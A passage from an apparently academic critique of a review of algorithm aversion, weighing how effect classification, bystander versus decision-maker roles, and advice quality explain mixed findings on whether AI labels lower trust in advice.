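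Even within a single dataset, the way effects are classified changes whether AI seems to do better or worse in decisions than on other measures, though none of these differences is large. Zehnle and colleagues classify 131 effects as behavioural responses, a group that presumably includes intentions. These effects average −0.22, which is more negative than the −0.11 for judgments of competence. But only 67 effects come from studies recorded as measuring behaviour, and those average −0.14, which is less negative than the −0.23 for all the others.

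In Reis and colleagues' second experiment, the AI label lowered people's willingness to follow the advice but had no clear effect on how many saved a link. A reviewer who counts willingness as a decision would conclude that the label affects decisions, while one who counts only actions would conclude that it probably doesn't. The participants' role is also unclear, because they were evaluating advice to strangers, as bystanders would, but the researchers asked them to imagine being the patients.

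In the X-ray experiments, the same radiologists rated the advice and made the diagnoses, so these experiments also don't compare bystanders with decision-makers. Since all the radiologists were decision-makers, their lower ratings of the AI's advice don't contradict the claim that bystanders have no preference. Their diagnoses only weakly test the claim about decision-makers, because the experiments could have missed a fairly large difference in reliance.

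The kind of decision probably also matters. Someone choosing a health plan is deciding for themselves and may have little besides the source to judge a recommendation by, whereas a radiologist is deciding about a stranger and can look at the X-ray. Jin and colleagues found that the preference for human advice was weaker when a decision felt remote or had little personal relevance. This fits the results for X-rays and for cadets identifying imaginary aircraft.

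Human labels also raised the ratings given by people who were clearly bystanders, such as the readers of news comments in Nahar and colleagues' study and the readers of stories about fictional characters in Landrum and colleagues'. Different definitions of "bystander" therefore don't fully explain the disagreement between experiments, and these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that bystanders don't care about the source.

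The review may have found no preference among bystanders partly because an AI's text can be good enough to make up for its label. Jin and colleagues describe bystanders as evaluating content generated by humans or AIs, and that content may differ. For example, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers to ethical dilemmas with those of a *New York Times* columnist. The 187 participants rated the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. Because the answers differed, this doesn't show that changing the name on a single answer would have no effect. Shekar and colleagues' participants also rated an AI's accurate medical answers higher than doctors' answers when they saw no labels, yet they trusted those same AI answers more when the label credited a doctor.

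Among the professionals, the auditors made the decisions that most clearly favoured the human source. Like the radiologists, they made a professional judgment about somebody else, so neither personal relevance nor the definition of a decision easily explains why the label affected the auditors more. Accountability may be part of the reason, since the label had its clearest effect when the client's estimate was based on detailed market data, which is also when the firm's evidence would be hardest to defend.
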